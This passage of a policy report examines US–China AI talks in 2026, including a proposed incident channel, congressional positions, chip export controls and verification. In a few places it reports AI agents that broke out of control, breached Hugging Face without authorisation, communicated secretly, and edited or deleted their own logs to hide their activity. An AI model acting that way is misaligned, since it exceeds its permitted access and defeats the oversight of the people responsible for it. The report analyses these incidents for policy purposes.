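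Even less is known about the dialogue itself. September's agreement called for an exchange by November, and Bessent had promised an exchange on testing methods. If specialists from the two governments met in Shenzhen, neither side seems to have publicised it. The leaders' meeting lasted about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and they spent part of it on trade, Taiwan and Iran.

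Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. At the end of November, it was unclear whether that meeting would put the guardrails in writing. Their trade truce, due to expire on 10 January 2027, gave both leaders another reason to attend.

### What the incident channel still lacks

The channel is the most practical result of the 2026 summits, but it is unfinished. Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident, how serious one must be to trigger an alert, or who would send and receive the message. Before Shenzhen, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count and "who sits at each end", according to The Straits Times.

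Experts who spoke to VOA after the September summit suggested incidents that the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Chan expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm. Melanie Sisson of Brookings named accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. The table shows why the choice of threshold matters by applying these ideas and the Americans' September proposal to three imaginary cases.

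| Possible trigger | An American agent copies Chinese government files but damages nothing | An American agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital | An agent breaks out of a test but stays inside its American lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access in the other country | Yes | Yes | No |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Accident during AI research | If it began in research | If it began in research | Yes |
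| Threat to national security | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Only the hospital case is fairly easy. Silence could do the most harm in the first case, since copying government files is what a spy would do. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, had the same worry about AI agents that get into sensitive infrastructure. The American proposal gives the least guidance, because each government decides for itself what threatens its security.

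Reporting the third case would require the most from the governments. An escape that stays inside a lab harms no one abroad, and reporting it would reveal something about an unreleased model to a rival. Yet a warning about a new kind of failure could help the other country's developers avoid it. A government might reasonably report such cases later, in the dialogue, and reserve the channel for emergencies.

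The system would need more than a threshold. If an American company's agents shut down the hospital, the company would first have to find out and then tell its own government. OpenAI learned that its agents had broken out in July only when the victim told it. Triolo argued that both countries would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before the governments could reliably report to each other.

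An official then has to judge whether the case meets the threshold and call somebody who can act on it. Triolo expected the work to require dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Sisson thought that an incident affecting nuclear command and control should reach both presidents quickly, which would require a route to them from the technical staff. The American official would also need permission to share enough detail to be believed. Triolo said that whether the channel lasted would depend on how the governments protected sensitive information.

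None of this requires a treaty, and the two countries have built something similar before. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing forum that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They find that such forums have lasted when they met regularly, kept to a narrow subject and gave both sides something useful. The September agreement has a narrow subject, but Washington and Beijing have not announced a timetable for regular meetings.

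### How much of this is continuity?

Trump, a Republican, has resumed the talks that Biden, a Democrat, began, and has expanded them in some ways. Biden sent a National Security Council official to Geneva, while Trump put his treasury secretary in charge and personally discussed AI with Xi. The Geneva talks produced no incident channel, although soon afterwards a commentary on China-US Focus suggested an AI incidents hotline.

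Trump did this without accepting limits on development. VOA reports that at the APEC summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, but also said that "we have to be careful". His position leaves room for exchanging test methods and reporting accidents, which need not slow American companies down. The "joint guardrails" could go further, but he has not said they will.

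The revival is decent evidence that presidents of both parties support talking to China about AI, but much weaker evidence that the talks are durable. No American president has yet inherited a working AI dialogue with China and kept it going. Biden's channel went out of use when he left office. Trump had his own reasons for restarting talks, and his officials had to negotiate a new channel two years after Geneva.

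His reasons could also change. Chan told AFP, in the report The Straits Times carried, that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve the talks. A president who thought China was catching up might see the same exchange of testing methods as helping a competitor.

The current arrangement also depends heavily on individuals. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, according to NDTV. Bessent proposed the channel, explained the aims of the dialogue and announced the military understanding, and he will probably leave office no later than Trump does. Biden's channel had the same weakness, though it depended on lower-ranking officials. Naming career officials to run the new channel would be an easy way to reduce that dependence, and they could start before the two governments agree on every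 definition.

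## How does Congress divide over talks with China?

Some members of each party want to talk to China about AI, and others distrust the idea. The parties divide over more ambitious proposals. Only Democrats signed the two September 2026 letters urging Trump to seek shared rules for frontier AI. Leaders of both parties agree on keeping advanced chips from China, and many of the Democrats who want talks also want the chip controls.

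| Date in 2026 | Member | Party | Position on talks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | Sen. James Lankford | Republican | In favour; wants some kind of international agreement |
| May | Sen. Andy Kim | Democrat | Open, but wants details |
| May | Sen. Richard Blumenthal | Democrat | Wary; expects theft of intellectual property |
| May | Sen. Jim Banks | Republican | Narrow talks only; no arms-control agreement |
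| 18 September | Reps. Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera, Sara Jacobs and 26 others | Democrats | Sustained dialogue, red lines and a crisis channel |
| 23 September | Sen. Chris Van Hollen and 16 others | Democrats | Formal agreement with verification; consider a mutual pause |
| 5 November | Rep. James Walkinshaw | Democrat | "Permanent, serious" dialogue |

### What individual members have said

After the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said the US and China would use the talks to look for ways to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". Semafor published the reactions of three senators and concluded that the debate didn't divide cleanly by party.

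Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the administration and wanted the two countries to discuss "parameters" so that there would be "some kind of international agreement". Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former State Department officer, thought the two most powerful countries needed some baseline relationship but wanted to know more before committing himself. Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said he didn't see a path "right now". He doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought a dialogue would probably involve intellectual property theft.

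These were quick reactions from only three senators to a plan with few details, but they show that a Republican could be more willing to talk with China than a Democrat.

*Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026) reproduces a letter that Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sent to five senior officials on 13 May. Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber capabilities, prompted the letter. Banks called it "wholly appropriate" for Trump to raise AI in Beijing. But he rejected a "grand bargain" or anything modelled on arms control, arguing that China had a long history of breaking commitments and that AI would be harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.

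Banks proposed a test for choosing topics. If a policy would serve American security even if China cheated, the United States should consider asking China to do the same. Requiring companies to protect their models from theft would pass, as would a nuclear human-control rule, because Americans would benefit from both whatever China did. A mutual pause in development would fail, because the United States would lose ground if China secretly carried on.

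Incident alerts are a harder case, but they probably pass. Washington might want to tell Beijing that a runaway American AI agent was an accident, even if Beijing would never do the same, because the warning could prevent retaliation.

The test's weakness is that it limits diplomacy to steps the United States would be willing to take alone. Banks would exclude every agreement in which each side would act only if the other did, and these are often the most useful. He would presumably answer that such an agreement is worthless if nobody can check compliance.

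Other members objected more to Trump's diplomacy than to talking. Before the summit, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP complained in *Select Committee Democrats Outline Priorities Ahead of Trump–Xi Meeting in Beijing* (2026) that the administration had not consulted Congress or said what it might give up. Ten Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, including Van Hollen, said afterwards that it was important to maintain dialogue with China but that Trump had failed to use the summit to advance American objectives. The Democrat Chris Coons and the Republican Pete Ricketts had led 16 senators in a resolution on the threat from China. Coons' *Senator Coons leads bipartisan group of senators highlighting Chinese threat* (2026) accuses Trump of being willing to make major concessions.

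Distrust of Trump as a negotiator would probably fade among Democrats if one of their own became president. Blumenthal's distrust of China would not.

The summer's AI incidents gave supporters of talks a more concrete argument. Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, said on 5 November that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*). His argument relies on China's self-interest, so it doesn't require anyone to trust Beijing.

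### The September letters

On 18 September, 29 House Democrats wrote to Rubio and Bessent. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists what they wanted the administration to pursue:

- shared standards and red lines for AI safety;
- a standing crisis channel, which the two governments would also use to report "anomalous events";
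- measures against the spread of advanced AI capability to third parties;
- contact between American and Chinese researchers on AI safety.

In a letter, 29 House Democrats described the purpose of a dialogue with China as "focused and practical". A week later the two governments agreed on an incident channel. The letter probably had little influence on the agreement, since Bessent was already working on such a channel, but the Democrats had asked for something close to what Trump then obtained.

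Van Hollen and 16 other Democratic senators asked for more in a letter to Trump on 23 September, the day before he met Xi in Washington. They wanted a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use frontier models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes their request for "technological verification" of any terms and for human control over autonomous systems.

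They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). They compared the task with US–Soviet arms control, in which two adversaries found ways to verify each other's compliance. Banks had rejected this comparison four months earlier. The senators added that the talks shouldn't delay stronger safeguards at home.

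Of the letter's requests, the pause is the furthest from the administration's position, but the senators asked Trump only to consider it. Because the letter made several requests, a signature doesn't show how strongly a senator felt about the pause.

More than a third of the Senate Democratic caucus and about one in seven House Democrats signed the letters. No Republican signed either, and none seems to have written a comparable one. Banks came closest, but he wrote alone and aimed to discourage the kind of agreement Van Hollen wanted.

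The absence of Republicans from the China letter is more telling because some had signed a letter calling for action on AI bills that same week. On 15 September, ten representatives asked House leaders to take up bills on AI oversight, security and transparency "immediately". FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* lists three Republicans among them: Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick. Five of the seven Democrats also signed the China letter three days later, but none of the three Republicans did.

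Republicans who worried about AI may therefore have been more willing to ask for rules at home than for diplomacy with China. But Democratic committee leaders organised the China letter and may not have invited any Republicans to sign. Republicans who supported the talks might also have preferred not to lecture a president of their own party in public just before a summit.

### Accusations of helping Beijing

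China critics in Congress have been harshest about private contacts with Chinese researchers and officials. In December 2023, a month after Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks, two Republicans attacked Microsoft over its president's visit to China's commerce minister. TodayHeadline's *Microsoft's cozy AI ties with China raise eyebrows on Capitol Hill* quotes Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House select committee on China, on the risks of "conducting AI research with our foremost adversary". Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who wanted Congress to block such partnerships, said China wanted AI supremacy to "degrade and defeat US capabilities".

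A similar argument broke out in April 2026 over a panel on Capitol Hill. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, planned to discuss international cooperation and AI's threat to human survival with Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who chairs a government-backed committee on AI governance. Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, accused Sanders of wanting to hand China "a seat at the table" in deciding how America handles AI. Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* reports that Harrigan also cited Beijing's decision to block Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus. He objected that Sanders was inviting Chinese experts to the panel while China was shutting American companies out of its AI industry.

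In written testimony to the select committee on China that same month, Yusuf Mahmood put China's frontier AI about seven months behind America's and described an "illicit, state-backed campaign" to extract American technology. For members who accept that account, a small leak could matter a great deal, because the American lead is short.

None of these three attacks targeted the government talks, though Harrigan's complaint about a seat at the table could easily extend to them. Blumenthal, by contrast, explicitly connected official talks with theft. A member could accept everything Gallagher and Mahmood said and still want a way to tell Beijing about an accident.

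Democrats on the select committee have also scrutinised China's AI. Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote to the commerce secretary in August about the department's AI testing centre, which had no permanent leader. He was concerned that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

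### Bills to limit ties with China

Hawley proposed the most complete break. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, would have banned trade in AI technology with China, American investment in Chinese AI and joint research with Chinese companies. The bans would have applied to businesses and researchers, not diplomats, so the two governments could probably still have talked. But the fourth request in the House letter might have been hard to meet if contact between safety researchers had led to joint work.

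Hawley is hostile to working with China and also fears AI's effects at home. In September 2026 he was leading a Senate investigation into the OpenAI breach of Hugging Face.

In June 2026, Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that contains a milder exclusion. It would have federal agencies build coalitions on AI standards with "like-minded governments", expressly excluding China, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The bill wouldn't forbid an incident channel, but it suggests that a bipartisan plan for international work on AI won't necessarily include China.

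Chip controls have attracted far more support. The main bills are all meant to slow China's access to computing power, but in different ways.

| Bill | What it would do | Sponsors named in press accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Overwatch Act | Require licences for advanced chips and let Congress block sales | Mast, Banks (Republicans); Warren (Democrat) |
| Chip Security Act | Crack down on chip smuggling | Huizenga (Republican); Foster (Democrat) |
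| Match Act | Press US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China | Ricketts (Republican) |
| GAIN AI Act | Make chip companies serve American buyers first | Banks (Republican); Warren (Democrat) |

Republicans had to oppose their own White House to support some of these measures. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 to 2, shortly after the administration said it would allow Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell its H200 chips to China. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, sponsored the bill with 15 Republican co-sponsors, although David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, opposed it.

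The vote on the chip bill is much stronger evidence of agreement between the parties than the Senate committee's quiet acceptance of the nuclear ban, because members voted by name and Republicans who voted yes opposed the president's adviser and a very rich company. The activist Laura Loomer called the bill "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight", according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). She warned that if Democrats won the House, their leader Hakeem Jeffries could approve chip sales to China.

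Broad support wasn't enough to enact the GAIN AI Act in 2025. The Senate passed it that October as part of its defence bill, but negotiators removed it after the White House and Nvidia objected. Senators tried again in July 2026 by adding the other three bills in the table to their version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA. Beijing denounced the curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

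### The Nvidia affair

A scandal then drew much more attention to the chip bills. On 29 October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed already faced allegations that it had helped restricted chips reach China. Huang acknowledged an affair on 8 November and resigned four days later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board reinstated him after Trump lobbied the directors. China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded.

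Mast released export licence records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then.

The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that Jeffries said on 9 November he would work to keep the chip restrictions in the final defence bill. Loomer's prediction about him has so far been wrong. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, also supported adding chip restrictions. By the end of the month, members were circulating revised wording that included a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or renting it remote access to them.

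The White House's position was less clear. It had not endorsed the bills, but it had supplied some of the AI Overwatch Act's language on overseas data centres. Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for leaving the measures out to avoid harming the American chip industry.

The chip restrictions and the nuclear ban are in the same Senate bill, but the leaders of both House parties have publicly backed only the restrictions. If negotiators include both, the restrictions will help the ban by giving many members a new reason to pass the bill. But if the White House fights the restrictions, the dispute could delay the whole bill and put the ban at risk.

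### Wanting both controls and talks

Several Democrats support both chip controls and talks. Elizabeth Warren signed Van Hollen's letter and co-sponsors the AI Overwatch Act with Banks. Meeks and Ami Bera led the House letter, and each has introduced a bill to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. *Rep. Bera Introduces Legislation to Require Congressional Approval* describes a bill that would require both the executive branch and Congress to approve such a sale. Van Hollen, Kim and Chuck Schumer signed a letter criticising Trump for suspending export controls during trade talks, according to Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Schumer, Warren and Cortez Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls*.

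Chip controls are meant to limit how quickly China can build powerful AI systems, including military ones, while talks about incidents and testing are meant to reduce the harm when a system fails or a criminal gets hold of it. A member who expects China to stay behind can still want a warning line, because an AI agent from a trailing country could also shut down a hospital. Schumer's push in September for Trump to restrict chips and chipmaking equipment was therefore compatible with other senators' support for an agreement on testing.

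The policies conflict if China demands chips in exchange for cooperation, and its delegation in Geneva had already pressed for looser export controls. Carnegie Endowment (2026) opposes any trade of "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease its controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety. Most Democrats who want both policies would probably agree, since their chip bills would make it harder for any president to offer such a trade.

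China could also refuse to talk while the controls remain. In November, Xi still met Trump three days after the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules, but that is only one case, and Xi had a trade truce to protect.

### The AI safety caucus

On 19 November, House members from both parties launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that will promote AI safety bills and arrange briefings after serious incidents. Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) lists three co-chairs and 26 other founding members. The co-chairs are Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Counting them, the caucus has 21 Democrats and eight Republicans. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) considers the Republican share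 notable because the White House has opposed regulating AI.

The caucus does not exist to promote talks with China. None of its five published aims mentions China or diplomacy, and only seven of its 29 members signed the September letter to Rubio and Bessent. All seven are Democrats, including Whitesides and Beyer. Khanna and Harrigan also joined the caucus, Harrigan seven months after his attack on Sanders.

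The caucus could still help the talks indirectly. The incident channel depends on companies reporting accidents to their own government, and several caucus members already want to require such reports. Trahan and Obernolte, both founding members, wrote such a requirement into their June draft. But their cooperation may not last. Lau and colleagues cite a November Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, another AI bill she and Obernolte had written together, and might go ahead without him.

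Voters have given members of Congress little guidance on China. In an NBC exit poll after the November elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres were major factors in their choice of candidate. The result doesn't separate fears about AI from objections to data centres, or show whether voters wanted their representatives to negotiate with Beijing.

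## Would frontier AI talks help a rival?

Exchanging accident alerts and testing methods with China would probably give it little help. A limit on AI development could help it a great deal, depending on how negotiators drafted it. Critics in Washington often attack both at once, with an accusation that contains five separate claims:

- talks leak know-how to Chinese developers;
- they slow the leading country more than the one behind;
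- nobody could verify what China promised;
- Beijing would offer safety talks in return for looser chip controls;
- China sends diplomats with no technical authority.

Anyone could raise the same objections to the nuclear human-control pledge, but few people in Washington do.

### Do talks leak know-how?

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, distinguish two ways talks could help a rival. Proliferation gives the rival knowledge it can use to build more dangerous AI. Unintended capabilities disclosure reveals what existing systems can do, which mostly helps the rival plan.

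An incident alert would carry little risk of proliferation. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese firm's servers, the sender would need to identify the affected systems, explain that nobody in Washington ordered the attack, and report whether the agents were still running. The alert would also reveal that the company had agents capable of the break-in, but companies and journalists already publish more than this. By mid-September the public knew that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had found a secret way to communicate and had edited and deleted their activity logs, as the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI disclosed six more cases of misbehaving agents the same week.

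The most sensitive part of an alert would be the security flaw the agents exploited, because other attackers could use it too. Officials could usually leave the flaw out, unless the victim needed to know about it to stop the damage.

Testing methods need more care. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that testers use techniques that draw out the most a model can do. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A Chinese lab that learned an unpublished technique like this could gain from it directly. A detailed test of weapons skills would also help a developer who wanted a model to have those skills, by measuring its progress.

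Much of the rest is public. The British government's AI institute publishes its testing software, Inspect, and several American developers publish frameworks that list the dangers they test for. A Chinese standards committee has published a similar framework, and its latest version covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. Officials could compare what to test for, when to test and how to report the results without exchanging techniques or test questions.

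A joint evaluation would expose the most. If American and Chinese officials tested an unreleased model together, each side would learn the model's limits and see how the other worked. Visiting testers might also need access to the computers running the model and could sabotage them. American and British government testers have run joint exercises, but their countries are allies. Testing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would be safer. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so both governments can already get them. The testers could also stick to less sensitive traits, such as how often a model makes things up.

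China also has better ways to get American know-how than diplomatic talks. On 8 September the FBI and two other US agencies issued a notice accusing Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). Several leading Chinese labs deny relying on the practice. If the agencies are right, cancelling the talks would leave China's larger source of American know-how in place.

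Washington would also learn from the talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that safety talks offer insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The United States may have more technical secrets to lose, but American companies publish a lot about their failures, so Chinese officials have less need for talks to learn about them.

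The United States has shared safety technology with an enemy before. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. The United States could easily share a form for reporting AI accidents without revealing sensitive information, but sharing an unpublished testing technique would reveal some.

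### Would talks slow the leader more than the follower?

The size of the American lead matters because a rival years behind could gain little from a pause of a few months. Estimates from 2026 vary. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told senators in May that the United States had a "six to 12 month lead", The Cipher Brief reported. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives a figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, that sounds much smaller. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* collects the most recent estimates, from late November.

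| Source and date in 2026 | Gap | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emil Michael, May | 6–12 months | An official's judgement; he also cited a government evaluation in which the lead had grown |
| Mozilla, September | 3–6 months | Open-weight models from any country against the best models |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October | 3% | Scores on one benchmark, LiveBench: 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic |
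| Epoch AI, autumn | 6–7 months | China's GLM 5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Artificial Analysis, late November | 47 points against 65 | An index of many benchmarks: Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Fable 5.2 |

These figures conflict less than they seem. A percentage gap compares scores, while a gap in months compares when each country reached a similar level. If the best models score close together on a test, a difference of two points could represent months of work or almost nothing.

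Rankings also change quickly. The Chinese model Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on Artificial Analysis' index in July to ninth by mid-September, after American companies released new models. The index has since added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so part of the 18-point gap in November comes from the change in method.

The best current estimate of the gap between released American and Chinese models is probably six to nine months. The nine-month figure is a projection by Tom's Hardware, which expects tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation to widen the gap. These public comparisons cannot include unreleased models.

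Alerts and exchanges of testing methods would hardly affect this lead, since neither requires a developer to stop or delay anything. Seth Center, who led the State Department's side in Geneva in 2024, suggests in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that Beijing may see American calls to slow down as a chance to promote its own models worldwide while Americans argue about safety. But American companies or regulators could slow down without any talks, and an agreement might then be the only way to get China to slow down too.

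Who benefits from actual limits depends on how they are drafted. Suppose Chinese labs are seven months behind, and the two governments ban anything more capable than today's best American model for nine months. American labs would have to stop advancing at once, while Chinese labs could continue for about seven months before reaching the cap. The two countries would be level when the ban ended. If the governments instead stopped all large training runs in both countries, the gap would stay roughly the same. This simple calculation assumes that Chinese labs would keep up their pace without new American models to learn from.

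Beijing has the opposite fear, that a freeze would lock it into second place. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, compares this attitude with China's nuclear policy. He argues that China seems to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating controls from behind, and may see a proposed AI deal as a hidden attempt to contain it. VOA reported Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, as saying that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. China is therefore least likely to accept the kind of limit that would best protect the American lead.

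### Could anyone verify a promise?

Inspectors could verify some compliance with an AI agreement, but not enough to support a limit on development. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), they would need to know whether a country was using its declared computers as it claimed and whether it had undeclared ones. The paper covers only large projects, which use thousands of AI chips for months.

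Large data centres are the easiest part to find. Satellite images and public records can help locate them, but an image of a building doesn't show what its computers are doing. A country might also hide smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that looking for secret data centres would be difficult and recommends tracking chips instead.

American officials have records of licensed chip exports, which give them a start. Those records miss smuggled chips and the ones that Chinese companies such as Huawei make at home. Finding out what a chip is being used for is harder still. Baker and colleagues describe three technical approaches:

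- security features inside the chips that log their activity;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors, such as power meters, that check whether the declared work accounts for the computing a site has done.

They expect that a determined government could get around all three until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary spying are available now, but nobody knows how well they would work. A Chinese engineer who reported a violation to foreigners would take an enormous risk.

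Test reports are easier to check if the model is open-weight, because anyone can download it and repeat the test. Michael's comment about a government evaluation shows that American officials already measure Chinese models. They can't do this with models that a lab keeps to itself, and many Chinese developers report little. Only five of the ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release in the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

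Beijing might not always know whether its own companies were complying. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that no rule gives independent evaluators ongoing access to a lab while it develops a model. The standards committee's framework includes safety checks by developers during training, but it is only guidance.

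Demanding proof also raises the risk of leaks. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre may learn how its owner protects it, and a partner who helps build the checking equipment could hide a flaw in it. Bucknall and colleagues still rate joint research on verification as one of the safer areas for cooperation, partly because developers could publish the designs and pay outsiders to find flaws. But no agreement on limits could satisfy a critic who insists on both complete proof and complete secrecy.

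How much this matters depends on what is promised. Kimmel recalls the 2015 pledge by both governments not to steal business secrets by cyber means "with the intent of providing competitive advantages". It soon failed, and neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A promise to answer a phone is much easier to check. When China's military did not take the American defence secretary's call during the 2023 spy balloon crisis, he knew at once that the line had failed. An AI incident channel could fail in the same way, but Washington would be no worse off than without one, as long as officials didn't take silence to mean that nothing had happened.

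### Would Beijing want chips in return?

Beijing would like looser chip controls. In November, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* presents Xi's warmth towards Trump in Shenzhen partly as an attempt to stop further controls. A commentator on China-US Focus acknowledged that official AI talks tend to stall over restrictions and sanctions.

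So far China has received no visible reward for talking. The understanding on military AI came days after the new chip rules, and Bessent expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He also said China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could already buy because it was developing its own. If that continues, permission to buy less advanced chips will be worth less to Beijing in a negotiation, though it would still want the most advanced ones.

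The risk of a trade remains. Kimmel wants chip controls to stay in the economic talks, but Bessent manages much of the economic relationship and also set up the AI dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads for China on trade. The two officials could easily discuss both subjects in one meeting, and a president who wanted a trade deal might ask them to.

American critics fear that China will use AI safety to loosen export controls, while Beijing fears that Washington will use it to justify more of them. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the September summit that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technology. In July, Xi called for human control of AI but criticised "overstretching the national security concept". Washington has cited national security for its blacklists and export controls, so Chinese officials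 have some reason to expect it to use AI safety the same way. A firm rule excluding chips from the AI dialogue would help with both fears.

Beijing also has reasons to talk that don't involve chips. The Los Angeles Times reported that China's spy chief had published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control, and an American official thought it accurately reflected private opinion in Xi's government. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who takes part in unofficial talks, describes Chinese participants who accept that they are behind in some areas but now think AI is too important not to discuss.

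But fear of AI doesn't guarantee that Beijing wants an agreement. Daniel Remler of CNAS told the Los Angeles Times that it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that China saw loss of control as an international problem requiring negotiation. China could try to deal with it through its own regulators.

### Does China send the wrong people?

The Geneva meeting gives this claim some support. The Chinese account published by Geopolitechs (2024) confirms that Yang Tao, a career diplomat, faced two American technology specialists there.

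But along with diplomats, Yang brought officials from China's science ministry, industry ministry, planning commission and cyberspace regulator, and from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, according to the White House (2024). These bodies fund, plan and regulate much of Chinese AI. The Japan Times (2024) reported about nine officials on each side, so most of these bodies could have sent only one or two people. Still, that was enough to answer technical questions if Beijing had wanted to.

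Center's explanation for the failure concerns the Chinese officials' instructions more than their expertise. He found them professional and courteous, but said they had decided to "play for geopolitical advantage". A delegation of engineers with the same instructions would probably have done no better. Center is describing the other side of a negotiation he took part in, and Chinese participants might well say the same about the Americans, who raised China's misuse of AI at that meeting.

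He also thinks conditions have improved since then, because more Chinese researchers take the risks seriously and having several capable models has made China more confident. Concordia AI's monthly count of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety was about 60% higher in April 2026 than in June 2025.

The United States has a similar problem with authority. Bessent, the treasury secretary, is not a computer scientist, and companies and universities hold much of the relevant knowledge in both countries. Kimmel suggests that negotiators invite public comments before the talks, as Washington did when it planned the new US–China Board of Trade. Chinese officials may have more authority than American ones in one respect, because their rules already require security assessments before companies launch some public AI services.

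### How does the nuclear pledge fare under the same objections?

The table compares the nuclear pledge with the modest talks now under way and with the limits on development that some Democrats want Trump to consider.

| Objection | Nuclear pledge | Alerts and testing methods | Limits on development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaks know-how | No | A little, if officials share unpublished techniques | Yes, through inspections |
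| Slows the leader | No | Hardly | Depends on the drafting |
| Cannot be verified | True | Partly true, but cheating gains little | Mostly true, and cheating could gain a lot |
| Invites demands for chips | Possible, but no known case | Possible, but no relief so far | Likely |
| China sends the wrong people | Needs military officers | Needs technical staff | Needs officials with power over the labs |

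Verification is the pledge's biggest weakness. An inspector would have to examine software and procedures in each country's most secret system, and a programmer could change the software the next day. The tools that Baker and colleagues propose wouldn't help much, because they are meant for projects that use thousands of AI chips. A program that launches missiles might need only an ordinary computer.

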